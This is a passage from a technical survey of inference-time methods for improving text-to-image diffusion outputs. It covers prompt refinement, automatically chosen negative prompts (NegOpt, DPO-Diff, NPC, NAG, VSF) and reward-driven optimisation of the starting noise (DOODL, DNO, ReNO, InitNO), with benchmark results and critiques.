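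Jaiswal and colleagues also had people evaluate the results, which few papers in this area do. Three raters compared pictures for 150 prompts and preferred the refined one 58.7% of the time. The automatic gains on hard prompts are much larger, partly because the human test mixed prompts of all kinds. The budget also doesn't count running the critic, and a stronger critic helps. On a subset of prompts, Gemini Pro reached 74.0% and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B reached 66.3%.

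*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model writes a structured prompt, a fixed image model draws it, and a Gemini model either accepts the picture or names the parts of the prompt to change. Once the main errors were gone, further rounds did little to improve the picture. Training the prompt writer improved the first picture and shortened the corrections that followed, which is a point in favour of Promptist's original idea of training the rewriter once, in advance.

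## Finding negative prompts automatically: NPC

Rewriting the prompt changes one of the two texts in the guidance formula. The other is the negative prompt, which can be found with the same kind of search. Using a negative prompt adds no computation in a model that already makes two noise predictions per step, because it replaces the empty prompt.

### What a negative prompt changes

Suppose the prompt is "a city street" and the user doesn't want cars. To keep the signs simple, let each prediction be two numbers, which give how far it would move the picture toward a street and toward cars. Streets in the training images usually have cars on them, so the prompt's prediction also moves the picture toward cars.

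| Prediction made with | Street | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, "a city street" | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| An empty prompt | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The negative prompt, "cars" | 0.5 | 0.9 |

At a guidance scale of 3, the empty prompt gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.6 for the street and 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.0 for the cars, so ordinary guidance amplifies both. With "cars" as the negative prompt, the street gets 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.0 and the cars get 0.9 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.6. The step now moves away from cars, but it also moves less far toward a street, because pictures of cars tend to have streets in them.

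Replacing the empty prompt with a negative prompt changes the guided prediction by −(w − 1) times the difference between the negative-prompt and empty-prompt predictions, where w is the guidance scale. The negative prompt therefore has a stronger effect as w increases.

### When it takes effect

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied when negative prompts take effect in Stable Diffusion 2, using 30 steps. They looked at cross-attention, the part of the network that relates the words of a prompt to each patch of the image. For a picture of a woman, attention for the word "glasses" settled on her face within the first 4 steps when the word was in the prompt, but took until step 8 when it was the negative prompt. Over ten pairs of prompts, the influence of negative nouns peaked at about step 5, and that of negative adjectives such as "ugly"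 levelled off at about step 10.

They explain that the network makes the two predictions separately from the same latent. The prediction for "glasses" has no face to put them on until the prompt has produced one. After that, both predictions contain glasses in the same place, and the subtraction cancels them. In one failed attempt to remove a potted plant, attention reached the right corner only at step 8, when the plant was almost complete.

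Ban and colleagues also found that a negative prompt can create the thing it names. Using "glasses" as the negative prompt for only the first three steps produced glasses in a picture that otherwise had none. They argue that subtracting a glasses-like pattern from an empty region leaves a glasses-like mark, which the network then starts to fill in. Predictions at neighbouring steps are also very similar, so the glasses keep forming after the negative prompt is removed. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses this side effect to push pictures toward unusual designs.

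For removing an object, they recommend using the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. By GPT-4V's judgement, this removed the object in 54% of pictures, compared with 63% when the negative prompt ran throughout, but it usually left the rest of the picture closer to the original. (The table's caption gives the two removal rates the other way round, but the paper's own ratio of 85% fits only this order.)

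Later work supports applying negative guidance in the early steps. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested a different form of negative guidance on SDXL with 25 steps, using the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry". Applying it at every step raised the ImageReward score from 0.791 to 0.906, and applying it for only the first quarter of the steps still gave 0.888. Different aims probably explain much of the disagreement. Deleting one object without disturbing the rest is easier once the layout has settled, but changing the overall look or the number of objects has to happen before then.

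### From hand-written lists to automatic search

In 2022, Stable Diffusion users were writing negative prompts by hand, often as long lists of faults such as "blurry, extra fingers". *Optimizing Negative Prompts for Enhanced Aesthetics and Fidelity in Text-To-Image Generation* (Ogezi and Shi, 2024) presented NegOpt, which trains a language model to write these lists and leaves the image model frozen. Ogezi and Shi first fine-tuned T5-small on 5,790 well-liked posts from the website Playground AI to produce a user's negative prompt from the ordinary one. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that gave the aesthetic score five times the weight of CLIP similarity.

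| Negative prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity | Mean human rank (1 is best of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08 | 32.16 | 3.42 |
| Written by users | 6.28 | 30.98 | 2.96 |
| NegOpt, imitation only | 6.28 | 30.58 | 2.82 |
| NegOpt, with reinforcement learning | 6.30 | 30.88 | 2.90 |

The pictures became more attractive but slightly less faithful to the prompts, and NegOpt's negative prompts did only a little better than the user-written ones it had learned from. NegOpt also barely adapts to the prompt. For a wolf, a woman's portrait and a cottage in the woods, it produced the same list ("elongated body, cropped image, red eyes" and so on), with "poorly drawn hands" added for the cottage. Using that list for every prompt would apparently work about as well as running the generator.

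Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, search for a new negative prompt for each request. Their method is DPO-Diff (the name has nothing to do with direct preference optimisation, a way of fine-tuning). It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 suggests up to five antonyms for each word of the prompt.
2. The program gives each candidate word an adjustable probability and feeds the network a weighted mixture of the words' embeddings. This makes the choice of words differentiable.
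3. It generates a picture partway without recording gradients, records them for one step, and estimates the finished picture from there. CLIP compares the estimate with the user's prompt, and the gradient of that loss adjusts the word probabilities.
4. It draws whole word lists from these probabilities, then recombines and mutates them, keeping the ones whose finished pictures match the prompt best.

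The one-step shortcut is necessary because computing the gradient through all 50 steps of the first Stable Diffusion would take about 750 GB of memory. DPO-Diff is strictly training-free, but step 3 requires access to the image model's internals. On a closed system, the evolutionary search in step 4 can run without step 3.

On 300 difficult prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, DPO-Diff lowered the CLIP loss (for example, from 0.87 to 0.81 on users' own prompts) and raised HPSv2 from 48.8 to 62.4 (rescaled to 0–100). HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so it isn't a fully independent check. When human judges rated how well the images followed the prompt, DPO-Diff matched or beat Promptist 79% of the time.

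Wang and colleagues found that searching over negative prompts worked better than searching over the prompt itself. Putting random antonyms in the negative prompt slightly lowered the average CLIP loss, while randomly replacing the prompt's words with synonyms slightly raised it. This is not a fair test of OPT2I and RATTPO, whose rewrites go well beyond swapping in synonyms.

### How NPC works

DPO-Diff picks its candidate words without seeing what went wrong. NPC (Negative Prompting for Image Correction) starts from a failed picture. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding What Not to Generate*, built it from existing models, with GPT-4.1 as the verifier and GPT-4o-mini as both captioner and proposer:

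1. The image model draws a picture from the prompt alone. The verifier decides whether it is correct, gives it a score from 0 to 1 and states a reason for any failure. If the picture is correct, NPC stops.
2. The captioner describes the picture in 90 to 160 words.
3. The proposer turns the failure reason and the caption into five short negative prompts. It may not include anything the user asked for.
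4. A program ranks the five using only the image model's text encoder.
5. The image model draws a new picture with the top-ranked negative prompt, and the verifier checks it. This continues down the list until a picture passes. If none does, NPC returns the one with the highest verifier score.

A request therefore takes between one and six pictures.

The ranking score estimates whether a negative prompt will push the picture toward the important words of the prompt. Let E(p), E(n) and E(t) be the average embeddings of the prompt, the negative prompt and one important word. The score is

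s(p, n) = average over important words t of cos(E(p) − E(n), E(t))

A simple rule picks whatever follows "a", "two" or another quantity as the important words. For "a jelly-like dolphin and a steel-reinforced dam", it picks "jelly-like" and "steel-reinforced". For "seven bears", it would pick "bears" and ignore the number, which is odd for a method that often targets counting errors.

### Negatives that have nothing to do with the mistake

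The proposer may suggest targeted negative prompts, which name the error, and untargeted ones, which name something harmless in the picture. In one example, the prompt was for a green fire hydrant, a black elephant and a brown television, but the hydrant came out yellow. The targeted negative prompt was "yellow fire hydrant" and the untargeted one was "vintage television".

Park and colleagues suggest that an untargeted negative prompt helps because suppressing incidental content frees attention for what the user asked for. They measured the share of cross-attention that went to the part of the prompt the model had got wrong. For the hydrant picture, it was 0.069 with no negative prompt, 0.075 with the untargeted one and 0.096 with the targeted one. Both kinds also raised it on ten further prompts. For "two teddy bears and three laptops", the untargeted "wooden table" raised attention to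 the word "three" from 0.058 to 0.070, while the targeted "one laptop" raised it to 0.064.

This evidence is weak. Some of the increases are as small as 0.0008, and the researchers chose by hand which words to measure after seeing the pictures. They also didn't test a negative prompt naming something absent from the picture. If "submarine" raised attention as much as "wooden table" did, the increase would have little to do with incidental content.

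### What NPC gained

GenEval++ has 280 prompts that combine counts, colours, positions and sizes. Imagine-Bench has 270 prompts for fantastical objects, such as a square football. T2I-CompBench tests compositions, and DPG-Bench tests long descriptions.

| Benchmark | Image model | Alone | With NPC | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval++ | SDXL | 6.1% | 41.7% | GPT-4.1 |
| GenEval++ | Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.6% | 57.1% | GPT-4.1 |
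| GenEval++ | FLUX.1-dev | 31.4% | 57.1% | GPT-4.1 |
| Imagine-Bench (0–10) | FLUX.1-dev | 6.06 | 6.80 | GPT-4.1 |
| T2I-CompBench | SDXL | 0.444 | 0.524 | Three older scorers |
| DPG-Bench | FLUX.1-dev | 84.0 | 85.4 | mPLUG-large |

Bagel, which was trained both to understand and to generate images, scored highest of the ten other models on GenEval++, with 37.1%. On Imagine-Bench, NPC scored almost the same as T2I-R1 (6.78), and it lowered FLUX's score from 7.13 to 6.76 on prompts that change an object's time or place. The gains on GenEval++ were largest for prompts with several requirements. FLUX's accuracy rose from 22.5% to 62.5% on prompts that give counts for several kinds of object, but only from 62.5% to 67.5%, or two pictures out of 40, on the simplest counting prompts.

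GPT-4.1 is both NPC's verifier and the judge on GenEval++, so NPC could be selecting pictures that suit this judge's particular errors. But a version with open Qwen models in all three roles scored 56.4%, which largely addresses this concern. The improvement on T2I-CompBench, which uses unrelated scorers, also reduces it.

A more serious problem is that NPC generates up to six pictures, while the baselines generate one. If every FLUX picture had an independent 31.4% chance of being correct, six attempts with a perfect verifier would succeed 90% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some prompts are much harder than others, but it could easily reach 57%. Park and colleagues don't report the obvious control of redrawing the picture up to five times with new noise and no negative prompt, using the same verifier.

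The ablations give some evidence that the choice of negative prompt matters. For each prompt, Park and colleagues generated one picture with a higher-ranked candidate and one with a lower-ranked candidate. The higher-ranked one got the better verifier score in 204 of 280 cases, compared with about 140 expected by chance. Ranking also cut the average number of attempts from 4.1 to 2.5. The caption contributes less. A proposer given only the prompt reached 53%, compared with 57% for the full method, a difference of about a dozen pictures.

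#### Running time and the comparison with DPO-Diff

Checking the first picture took 2.8 seconds, captioning 4.6, proposing 0.8 and ranking 23.5, for a total of about 32 seconds before the first redrawing. Park and colleagues call the increase marginal, which understates it. Ranking saves 1.6 attempts, so it reduces the total time only if drawing and checking a picture takes more than about 15 seconds. That is true of FLUX.1-dev with 50 steps but not of a four-step model. The ranking ran on a CPU, so moving it to a GPU would probably help.

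The supplement to *Guiding What Not to Generate* compares NPC with DPO-Diff on T2I-CompBench and reports average scores of 0.524 for NPC and 0.375 for DPO-Diff. On the same test, plain SDXL scores 0.444 and the older Stable Diffusion 2 scores 0.367. The supplement doesn't name the image model behind the DPO-Diff score, so much of the gap may come from a weaker model. It also describes DPO-Diff as requiring training and not being designed for alignment with the text, although Wang and colleagues optimised that alignment and trained no model.

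In an example from the supplement, the prompt was "A brown bird and a blue bear". DPO-Diff's negative prompt was "Flaw, Scary, human, replica", and NPC's was "Two bears, light blue color, grassy area". The NPC list at least addresses a mistake in the picture.

### Models that don't accept an ordinary negative prompt

Many recent models make only one prediction per step. FLUX.1-dev, for example, was trained by distillation to produce a guided result in a single prediction. Using a negative prompt requires a second prediction, which doubles the work. Chen and colleagues measured an increase from 487 to 975 milliseconds per step. NPC avoids most of this extra time by using its negative prompts in only the first three of 50 steps, because Park and colleagues found that their influence is negligible after that.

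Negative prompts also work poorly in models with one to eight steps. Guidance works when the two predictions are similar pictures that differ mainly in the unwanted content. Over dozens of small steps they stay similar, but a few-step model produces an almost finished picture right away, so the prompt and the negative prompt lead to two unrelated pictures. Subtracting one from the other leaves artefacts. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2026) shows a winter landscape from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo in which the negative prompt "lake" failed to remove the lake and left the trees oversaturated.

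#### Normalised attention guidance

Chen and colleagues moved the subtraction inside the network. At each attention layer, an image patch collects information from the words of a prompt, and their method, NAG, does this once with the prompt (Z⁺) and once with the negative prompt (Z⁻). It then pushes the result away from Z⁻:

Z̃ = Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻)

Too strong a push produces values unlike those the later layers were trained on. NAG therefore shrinks Z̃ if its size, the sum of its absolute values, exceeds τ times that of Z⁺. It then mixes a fraction α of the result with 1 − α of Z⁺.

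Suppose Z⁺ is (1, 1) and Z⁻ is (0.5, 2), where the second number represents the unwanted content. With the default settings for FLUX (φ = 4, τ = 2.5, α = 0.25), the push gives (3, −3), which is three times the size of Z⁺. Shrinking this to 2.5 times the size of Z⁺ gives (2.5, −2.5), and mixing that with Z⁺ gives (1.375, 0.125). The unwanted part falls from 1 to 0.125, while the wanted part rises from 1 to 1.375. An earlier method, NASA, subtracts a multiple of Z⁻ without this shrinking and mixing, and it broke pictures on the four-step FLUX.1-schnell even at low strength.

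Chen and colleagues tested NAG mainly with "Low resolution, blurry" as the negative prompt. On FLUX.1-schnell, NAG raised ImageReward from 1.029 to 1.099. By the Bradley–Terry rule, that gap implies only about 52% of people would prefer the new picture. But in a user study on 100 prompts from *Pick-a-Pic*, votes for NAG exceeded votes against it by 33.9 percentage points on visual appeal and 25.0 on match to the text. The two tests used different prompts, but ImageReward may well understate the improvement. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which already has ordinary guidance, the margins were 15.5 and 9.2 points.

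NAG's overhead depends on how much of the network it has to run twice. It adds 13% to the time for each step in SANA, 22% in SDXL, 43% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 87% in FLUX, where ordinary guidance adds only slightly more. Using NAG in only the first of FLUX.1-schnell's four steps reduced the increase in total time from 78% to 40% and kept nearly all of the gain.

#### Value Sign Flip

NAG pushes equally hard everywhere in the picture, including places where the unwanted thing would never appear. Value Sign Flip (VSF), by Guo and Du, adjusts the strength patch by patch. In attention, each word has a key, which determines how strongly a patch draws on it, and a value, which is the information the patch receives. VSF puts the words of both prompts into one attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

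Z = softmax(Q[K⁺, K⁻]ᵀ/√d) [V⁺, −αV⁻]

Suppose the negative prompt is "umbrella". An image patch above someone's head matches that word closely and might give it 60% of its attention, so the word's reversed values change the patch a lot. A patch of pavement might give it only 2% and hardly change. In models that process words and image patches together, the reversed values would also corrupt the prompt's own words, so VSF allows only the image patches to attend to them.

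Guo and Du tested this on 200 deliberately awkward pairs, such as a bicycle without wheels, with two pictures for each. A VLM judged whether the main object was present and the unwanted part absent, and rated quality. All but one of these methods ran on few-step models.

| Method | Main object present | Unwanted part absent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 99.0% | 19.5% | 0.968 |
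| Ordinary guidance, 28 steps | 100% | 30.0% | 0.956 |
| NASA | 97.0% | 38.0% | 0.867 |
| NAG, default settings | 99.3% | 22.0% | 0.968 |
| NAG, tuned for removal | 97.5% | 32.0% | 0.901 |
| VSF, tuned for quality | 98.0% | 42.0% | 0.986 |
| VSF, tuned for removal | 87.0% | 54.5% | 0.952 |

VSF takes about 3 seconds per picture. Generating a picture and then removing the unwanted part with an editing model succeeded 48.8% of the time and took 55 seconds. GPT-4o, a closed model, succeeded more often than all of these (70.5%) and took 47 seconds. In a human check of only 20 pictures per method, VSF also removed the unwanted part more often, with 11 successes against 5 for the NAG version tuned for removal.

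### Negation, lost content and what the gains measure

Writing "without glasses" in the prompt would be simpler, but it often fails. Guo and Du note that asking for a scientist who isn't wearing glasses can produce glasses more often than asking for a scientist. The text encoder gives "with wheels" and "without wheels" nearly the same embedding, so the image model receives little information beyond the mention of wheels. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) measures how well models follow negation by taking the rate at which something appears when the prompt asks for it and subtracting the rate when the prompt excludes it. If glasses appeared in 90% of pictures when requested and 70% when excluded, the index would be 0.20. A model that always followed the prompt would score 1. A negative prompt avoids the problem because it names the unwanted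 thing directly. NPC instructs its proposer never to write "no", "without" or "not".

However, naming the thing plainly can also remove content the user wanted. In the street example, excluding cars weakened the street. Similarly, with VSF, the stronger settings lost the main object in 13% of pictures. In *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, Chang, Kim and Choi have a VLM choose new negative prompts while the picture is forming, and also report a trade-off between the strength of the negative guidance and how well the picture matches the text. The right strength also varies between requests. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) needed separate settings for each of its five test prompts, depending on the size and importance of the object to be removed, and found no scheme that worked for all five.

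NegOpt mainly improves preference, with some loss of faithfulness. NPC improves faithfulness, but Park and colleagues report no human ratings, so it is unknown whether people prefer the corrected pictures. Human evaluations support gains in both for NAG, though most used a negative prompt about image quality. With VSF, the two goals can conflict. Guo and Du chose not to score their pictures with HPSv2 or ImageReward because those models might score a bicycle with no wheels lower for looking wrong, even when the user asked for one.

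## Optimising the starting noise by gradient: DNO and ReNO

Improving the prompt or negative prompt still leaves the starting noise random. A program can instead keep both texts fixed and search for noise that earns a higher reward. Noise is easier to search than wording because its values are continuous, so the gradient of the reward gives a direction in which to change all of them at once.

### Why two noises give different pictures

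Given the prompt "A cat and a dog", Stable Diffusion draws both animals from some starting noises but fails with others. In *INITNO*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found signs of these failures in the first denoising step. When the prompt asked for a rabbit and a crown, the word "crown" received much less attention in that step than "rabbit", and the finished picture had no crown. In another case, the regions for an apple and a pear overlapped from the start, and the model drew a mixture of the two fruits.

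Pure noise contains chance patterns, and the network's first prediction turns some of them into faint shapes. Each later step starts from the previous step's output, so an object missing from these early shapes may never appear in the image.

### How a reward reaches the noise

Let z_T be the starting noise, z_0 the final latent, x the decoded picture and r its reward. The chain rule gives the effect of the noise on the reward as a product:

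∂r/∂z_T = (∂r/∂x) · (∂x/∂z_0) · (∂z_0/∂z_1) · … · (∂z_{T−1}/∂z_T)

The leftmost factor describes how the score changes with each pixel. The next one carries that through the decoder, and each of the others carries it back through one denoising step. One round of optimisation has four steps:

1. Generate a picture from the current noise.
2. Score it with a reward model.
3. Work backwards through the decoder and all the denoising steps to get the gradient.
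4. Move the noise a small distance along the gradient, then start again.

The next picture needs a new search.

Step 3 needs the intermediate values inside the network from every call, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) puts the total for 50 steps at nearly a terabyte for the best models of the time.

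The usual way to reduce memory use is gradient checkpointing. The program stores only the latents between steps, then runs each step again when the backward pass reaches it. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50 latents contain about 820,000 numbers, or a few megabytes. Memory use stays close to what a single step needs, but the time still grows with the number of steps, and each step runs twice.

A long product is also numerically unstable. If each of 50 steps multiplied a small change by 1.1, the gradient would end up about 117 times as large, and if each multiplied it by 0.9, the gradient would shrink to about 0.5% of its size.

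### DOODL

Wallace and colleagues were the first to optimise a diffusion model's starting noise in this way. Their method, DOODL, uses a sampler called EDICT, which carries two latents and updates each one using the other. Simple arithmetic can undo each step exactly, so a program can recompute the earlier latents during backpropagation instead of storing them. *DITTO* (2024), which applies noise optimisation to music, points out that DOODL's published code doesn't do this, but uses ordinary checkpointing and makes four times as many network calls as standard backpropagation. Exact inversion would save more memory but raise the number of calls to six times that of standard backpropagation.

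After each update, DOODL averages the two latents and rescales the result to the length of the original noise. It also limits each update and adds a little randomness, which helps keep the pictures realistic.

To test whether DOODL makes pictures more attractive, Wallace and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score for eight prompts with 16 noises each. People preferred the optimised picture in 58% of comparisons and the original in 31%, with the rest tied. But DOODL narrowly beat (48% to 45%) a much simpler method that adjusts the latent during a single generation, using a rough estimate of the finished picture. Wallace and colleagues observed that DOODL was more likely to warp objects, which people dislike.

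It is also very slow, taking ten minutes per image according to Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) in *ReNO*. In their own direct test, it took 20 minutes and 40 GB of memory.

Much of that computation may be unnecessary. In *You Only Look One Step*, Dou, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the final latent as the starting noise plus the sum of all the updates. They compute the gradient through the first step's update and treat the later updates as constants, which cuts the computation by about 90%. The resulting gradient is approximate, but it matched the style of a reference image better than DOODL's full gradient did (a style error of 268 against 357), with almost the same match to the prompt. They suggest that skipping the long product avoids exploding gradients.

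### DNO

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, keep the full chain but adjust more of the noise. Their method, DNO, uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of 50 steps, and it optimises all of those additions along with the starting noise:

maximise r(G(z)) over z = (x_T, z_1, …, z_T)

Here x_T is the starting noise, z_1 to z_T are the noises added at each step, and G(z) is the resulting picture. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, including the added noises raises the number of adjustable values from 16,384 to more than 800,000. The update is the same as above, with checkpointing and the Adam optimiser.

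In tests by Tang and colleagues, the reward rose in fewer gradient steps than when they optimised only the starting noise, which they attribute to finer control over the generation. They also prove that, for plain gradient ascent with small enough steps on a smooth reward, the average reward never falls from one update to the next, though this does not guarantee better images.

#### When the noise stops looking like noise

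With the prompt "black duck" and average brightness as the reward, DNO produced a white duck after 50 updates. The image model was trained on Gaussian noise, and the optimiser had moved to noise that random sampling would practically never produce. The network's predictions become unreliable on such inputs. An array of zeros is an extreme case. The Gaussian density is highest there, yet random draws never come near it, and Stable Diffusion makes nothing recognisable from it.

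Tang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that checks whether the noise still has the statistics of Gaussian noise:

1. Shuffle the entries at random and cut them into m pairs.
2. Measure how far the average pair is from zero, and how far the pairs' covariance is from that of independent Gaussian numbers.
3. Use two standard inequalities to bound the probability, p₁ and p₂, of deviations that large in true Gaussian noise.
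4. Repeat for 100 shuffles and average the logarithms.

The objective becomes

maximise r(G(z)) + γ · E[log p₁ + log p₂]

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and the expectation is over shuffles. Shuffling makes the check more robust, and it is legitimate because Gaussian noise remains Gaussian in any order.

The check is sensitive to very small shifts. If a is the length of the average pair, then p₁ = 2exp(−ma²/4), capped at 1. A single Stable Diffusion latent has m = 8,192 pairs. Adding 0.035 to every entry would be too small a change to notice in any one of them, but it would make a about 0.05 and lower p₁ to around 1%.

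In equally bright pictures, black animals were more likely to stay black with the penalty, because the optimiser brightened the background instead. The noise drifted less for reward models trained on human choices, and a penalty a tenth as strong was enough. Even so, optimising the aesthetic score without the penalty lowered the pictures' HPSv2 and PickScore, and the penalty stopped that decline. The penalty can't help when a reward model overrates something the image model draws normally, such as oversaturated sunsets.

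#### Rewards without gradients

Some rewards return only a number, such as the size of a compressed file or the score from a closed model. For these, DNO estimates how the reward responds to changes in the picture. It generates a few pictures x′ from slightly altered noise and compares each with the current picture x:

H = average of (r(x′) − r(x)) · (x′ − x)

H points toward small changes in the picture that raised the reward. DNO then backpropagates H through the image model using the model's exact gradient. With four extra pictures per update, this was much faster than treating the image model and the reward together as a black box. A variant that added random noise to the pixels did badly on the aesthetic score, because the scorer is meant for real pictures, not grainy ones. DNO still needs the image model's gradients, so it won't work on a closed generator, unlike a search that only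 tries different noises.

*Reward Score Matching* (2026) shows that this estimator has the same structure as some fine-tuning updates. Both multiply random perturbations by the resulting rewards, but the estimator is used to update the noise, while fine-tuning updates the model's weights. Techniques that make such fine-tuning more efficient could therefore also help when optimising the noise.

#### What DNO gained

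Tang and colleagues optimised each of three scores separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Times are for one A800 GPU, and the fine-tuning results come from the original papers.

| Method | Time | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2 seconds per picture | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| Best-of-N | 10 minutes per picture | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| DNO | 1 minute per picture | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
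| DNO | 3 minutes per picture | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO, longest run | more than 3 minutes per picture | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
| DDPO (fine-tuning) | about 56 hours, once | 7.18 | 0.287 | – |
| AlignProp (fine-tuning) | about 12 hours, once | 8.94 | 0.330 | – |

Three minutes of DNO beat ten minutes of generating pictures and keeping the best, and longer runs came close to the best fine-tuned model. But at three minutes each, DNO makes only 240 pictures in 12 hours, so fine-tuning is better for making thousands of pictures with the same reward. DNO makes more sense for a few pictures, or when the reward changes often. It also needs only 15 to 20 GB of memory.

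Using fewer denoising steps helps considerably. Within one minute, DNO reached an aesthetic score of 6.77 with 20 steps, compared with 5.75 with 50.

All these numbers are the scores that DNO was optimising, and no people rated the images. When DNO optimised the aesthetic score, the penalty's reported benefit was that the other two preference scores did not fall. If people would like the pictures as much more as a three-point increase on a ten-point scale implies, those two scores should have risen noticeably.

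### ReNO

Eyring and colleagues avoid the long chain by using image models that need only one step. Other researchers had already distilled these models from slower ones, so ReNO (Reward-based Noise Optimization) requires no training. The gradient passes through only the reward model, the decoder and one network call, so there is no long product of derivatives to make it explode or vanish.

The update is

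ε_new = ε + η∇[K(ε) + Σ λ_i R_i(G(ε, p), p)]

where ε is the noise, p the prompt, η the step size, R_i the reward models with weights λ_i, and K a term that keeps the noise at a plausible length. ReNO runs for 50 iterations, limits the size of each gradient and returns the highest-scoring picture it came across, which need not be the last.

#### The norm penalty

The length, or norm, of an array is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. ReNO uses the log-probability of that length for Gaussian noise with d entries, leaving out a constant:

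K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

A 4 × 64 × 64 latent has d = 16,384 entries. The square of each entry averages 1, so the latent's length is close to √16,384 = 128. Its standard deviation across draws is about 0.7. K is highest at a length of almost exactly 128. It is about 4 lower at 130 and about 140 lower at 140, and it falls without limit as the length approaches zero.

This keeps the optimiser from raising the reward by scaling the noise up or down, but it doesn't restrict the noise's pattern. An array with 1 in every position also has a length of exactly 128, so K is as high for it as for real noise. DNO's check would reject this array because its average is 1 instead of close to 0. ReNO's only other protections are the small number of iterations and the mixture of rewards.

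#### Why it combines four rewards

Eyring and colleagues tested each reward alone on SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Colour, shape and texture are faithfulness scores from T2I-CompBench.

| Reward optimised | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.65 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.48 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.75 |
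| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.70 |

CLIPScore and ImageReward improved faithfulness but made the pictures slightly less attractive by this measure. HPSv2 and PickScore improved both, with smaller gains in faithfulness. The combination gave the best faithfulness and about half of the largest aesthetic gain. Most of its faithfulness gain came from ImageReward, which improved faithfulness nearly as much on its own.

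#### Benchmarks and people's choices

On GenEval, ReNO raised SD-Turbo from 0.49 to 0.62, SDXL-Turbo from 0.54 to 0.65 and FLUX.1-schnell from 0.64 to 0.72. FLUX.1-dev, a slower model from the same family as FLUX.1-schnell, scored 0.68. ReNO's rewards don't use GenEval's object detector, and the detector agrees fairly well with people for generators of this age, so these are solid gains in faithfulness to the prompt.

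The gains were uneven, however. SD-Turbo's counting score rose from 0.38 to 0.60, but its position score rose only from 0.07 to 0.12. Su and colleagues found that ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 barely distinguish correct spatial relations from wrong ones. These models' gradients therefore carry little information about where objects should go. Eyring and colleagues noticed that quite different image models had similar scores after ReNO, and they too suspect that the reward models limit the scores.

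Eyring and colleagues also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk with the PartiPrompts collection. People preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo 77% of the time, and to the much larger SDXL with 50 steps more than 60% of the time. With ReNO, HyperSDXL, a stronger one-step model, narrowly beat Stable Diffusion 3, at 54%. They warn that such ratings can be noisy, but 77% is too large a preference to dismiss. The average aesthetic score rose by only 0.06 in the earlier test, so people may have preferred the ReNO images largely because they matched the prompt better.

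#### Time and memory

| Image model | Time for 50 iterations | Memory | Picture size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 20 seconds | 15 GB | 512 × 512 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 30 seconds | 21 GB | 512 × 512 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 30 seconds | 50 GB | 512 × 512 |
| HyperSDXL | 50 seconds | 39 GB | 1024 × 1024 |

These times are for an A100 GPU. They are much longer than the fraction of a second a one-step model normally takes, but a few iterations already help. When Eyring and colleagues stopped ReNO after about seven seconds, the time SDXL needs for one 50-step picture, SD-Turbo still beat SDXL on colour, shape and texture.

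They also compared ReNO with DOODL using the same CLIP reward on 50 prompts per category. DOODL changed Stable Diffusion 2.1's colour, shape and texture scores by +5.1, −0.8 and +1.2 points in 20 minutes. ReNO raised SD-Turbo's scores by 9.7, 18.4 and 17.8 points in ten seconds. The image models differ, but a gap this large is strong evidence that the shorter chain works better.

### InitNO and the limits of the model's own attention

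InitNO, from Guo and colleagues, uses no reward model. It judges the noise by the image model's attention maps in the first denoising step, before there is any picture to score. Two numbers decide whether the noise is valid:

- **Response.** For each requested object, find the image patch that attends to it most strongly. The score is 1 minus the weakest of these values, and it must be below 0.2. A high score suggests a missing object.
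- **Conflict.** For each pair of objects, measure how much the regions around those patches overlap. Identical regions score 0.5, and the average must be below 0.3. A high score suggests that the objects will merge.

If the noise fails, InitNO adjusts it by gradient. It learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and uses μ + σε as the new noise, rather than moving the entries freely. A heavily weighted KL term keeps μ near 0 and σ near 1. After 50 failed updates it draws fresh noise, and after five rounds it uses the best noise found.

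Each InitNO update needs only the first denoising step, with no decoder or scoring model in memory, so the method is practical on a small GPU. But it can only correct problems that show up in the attention maps, which don't show whether the picture is attractive or whether it has three dogs instead of four.

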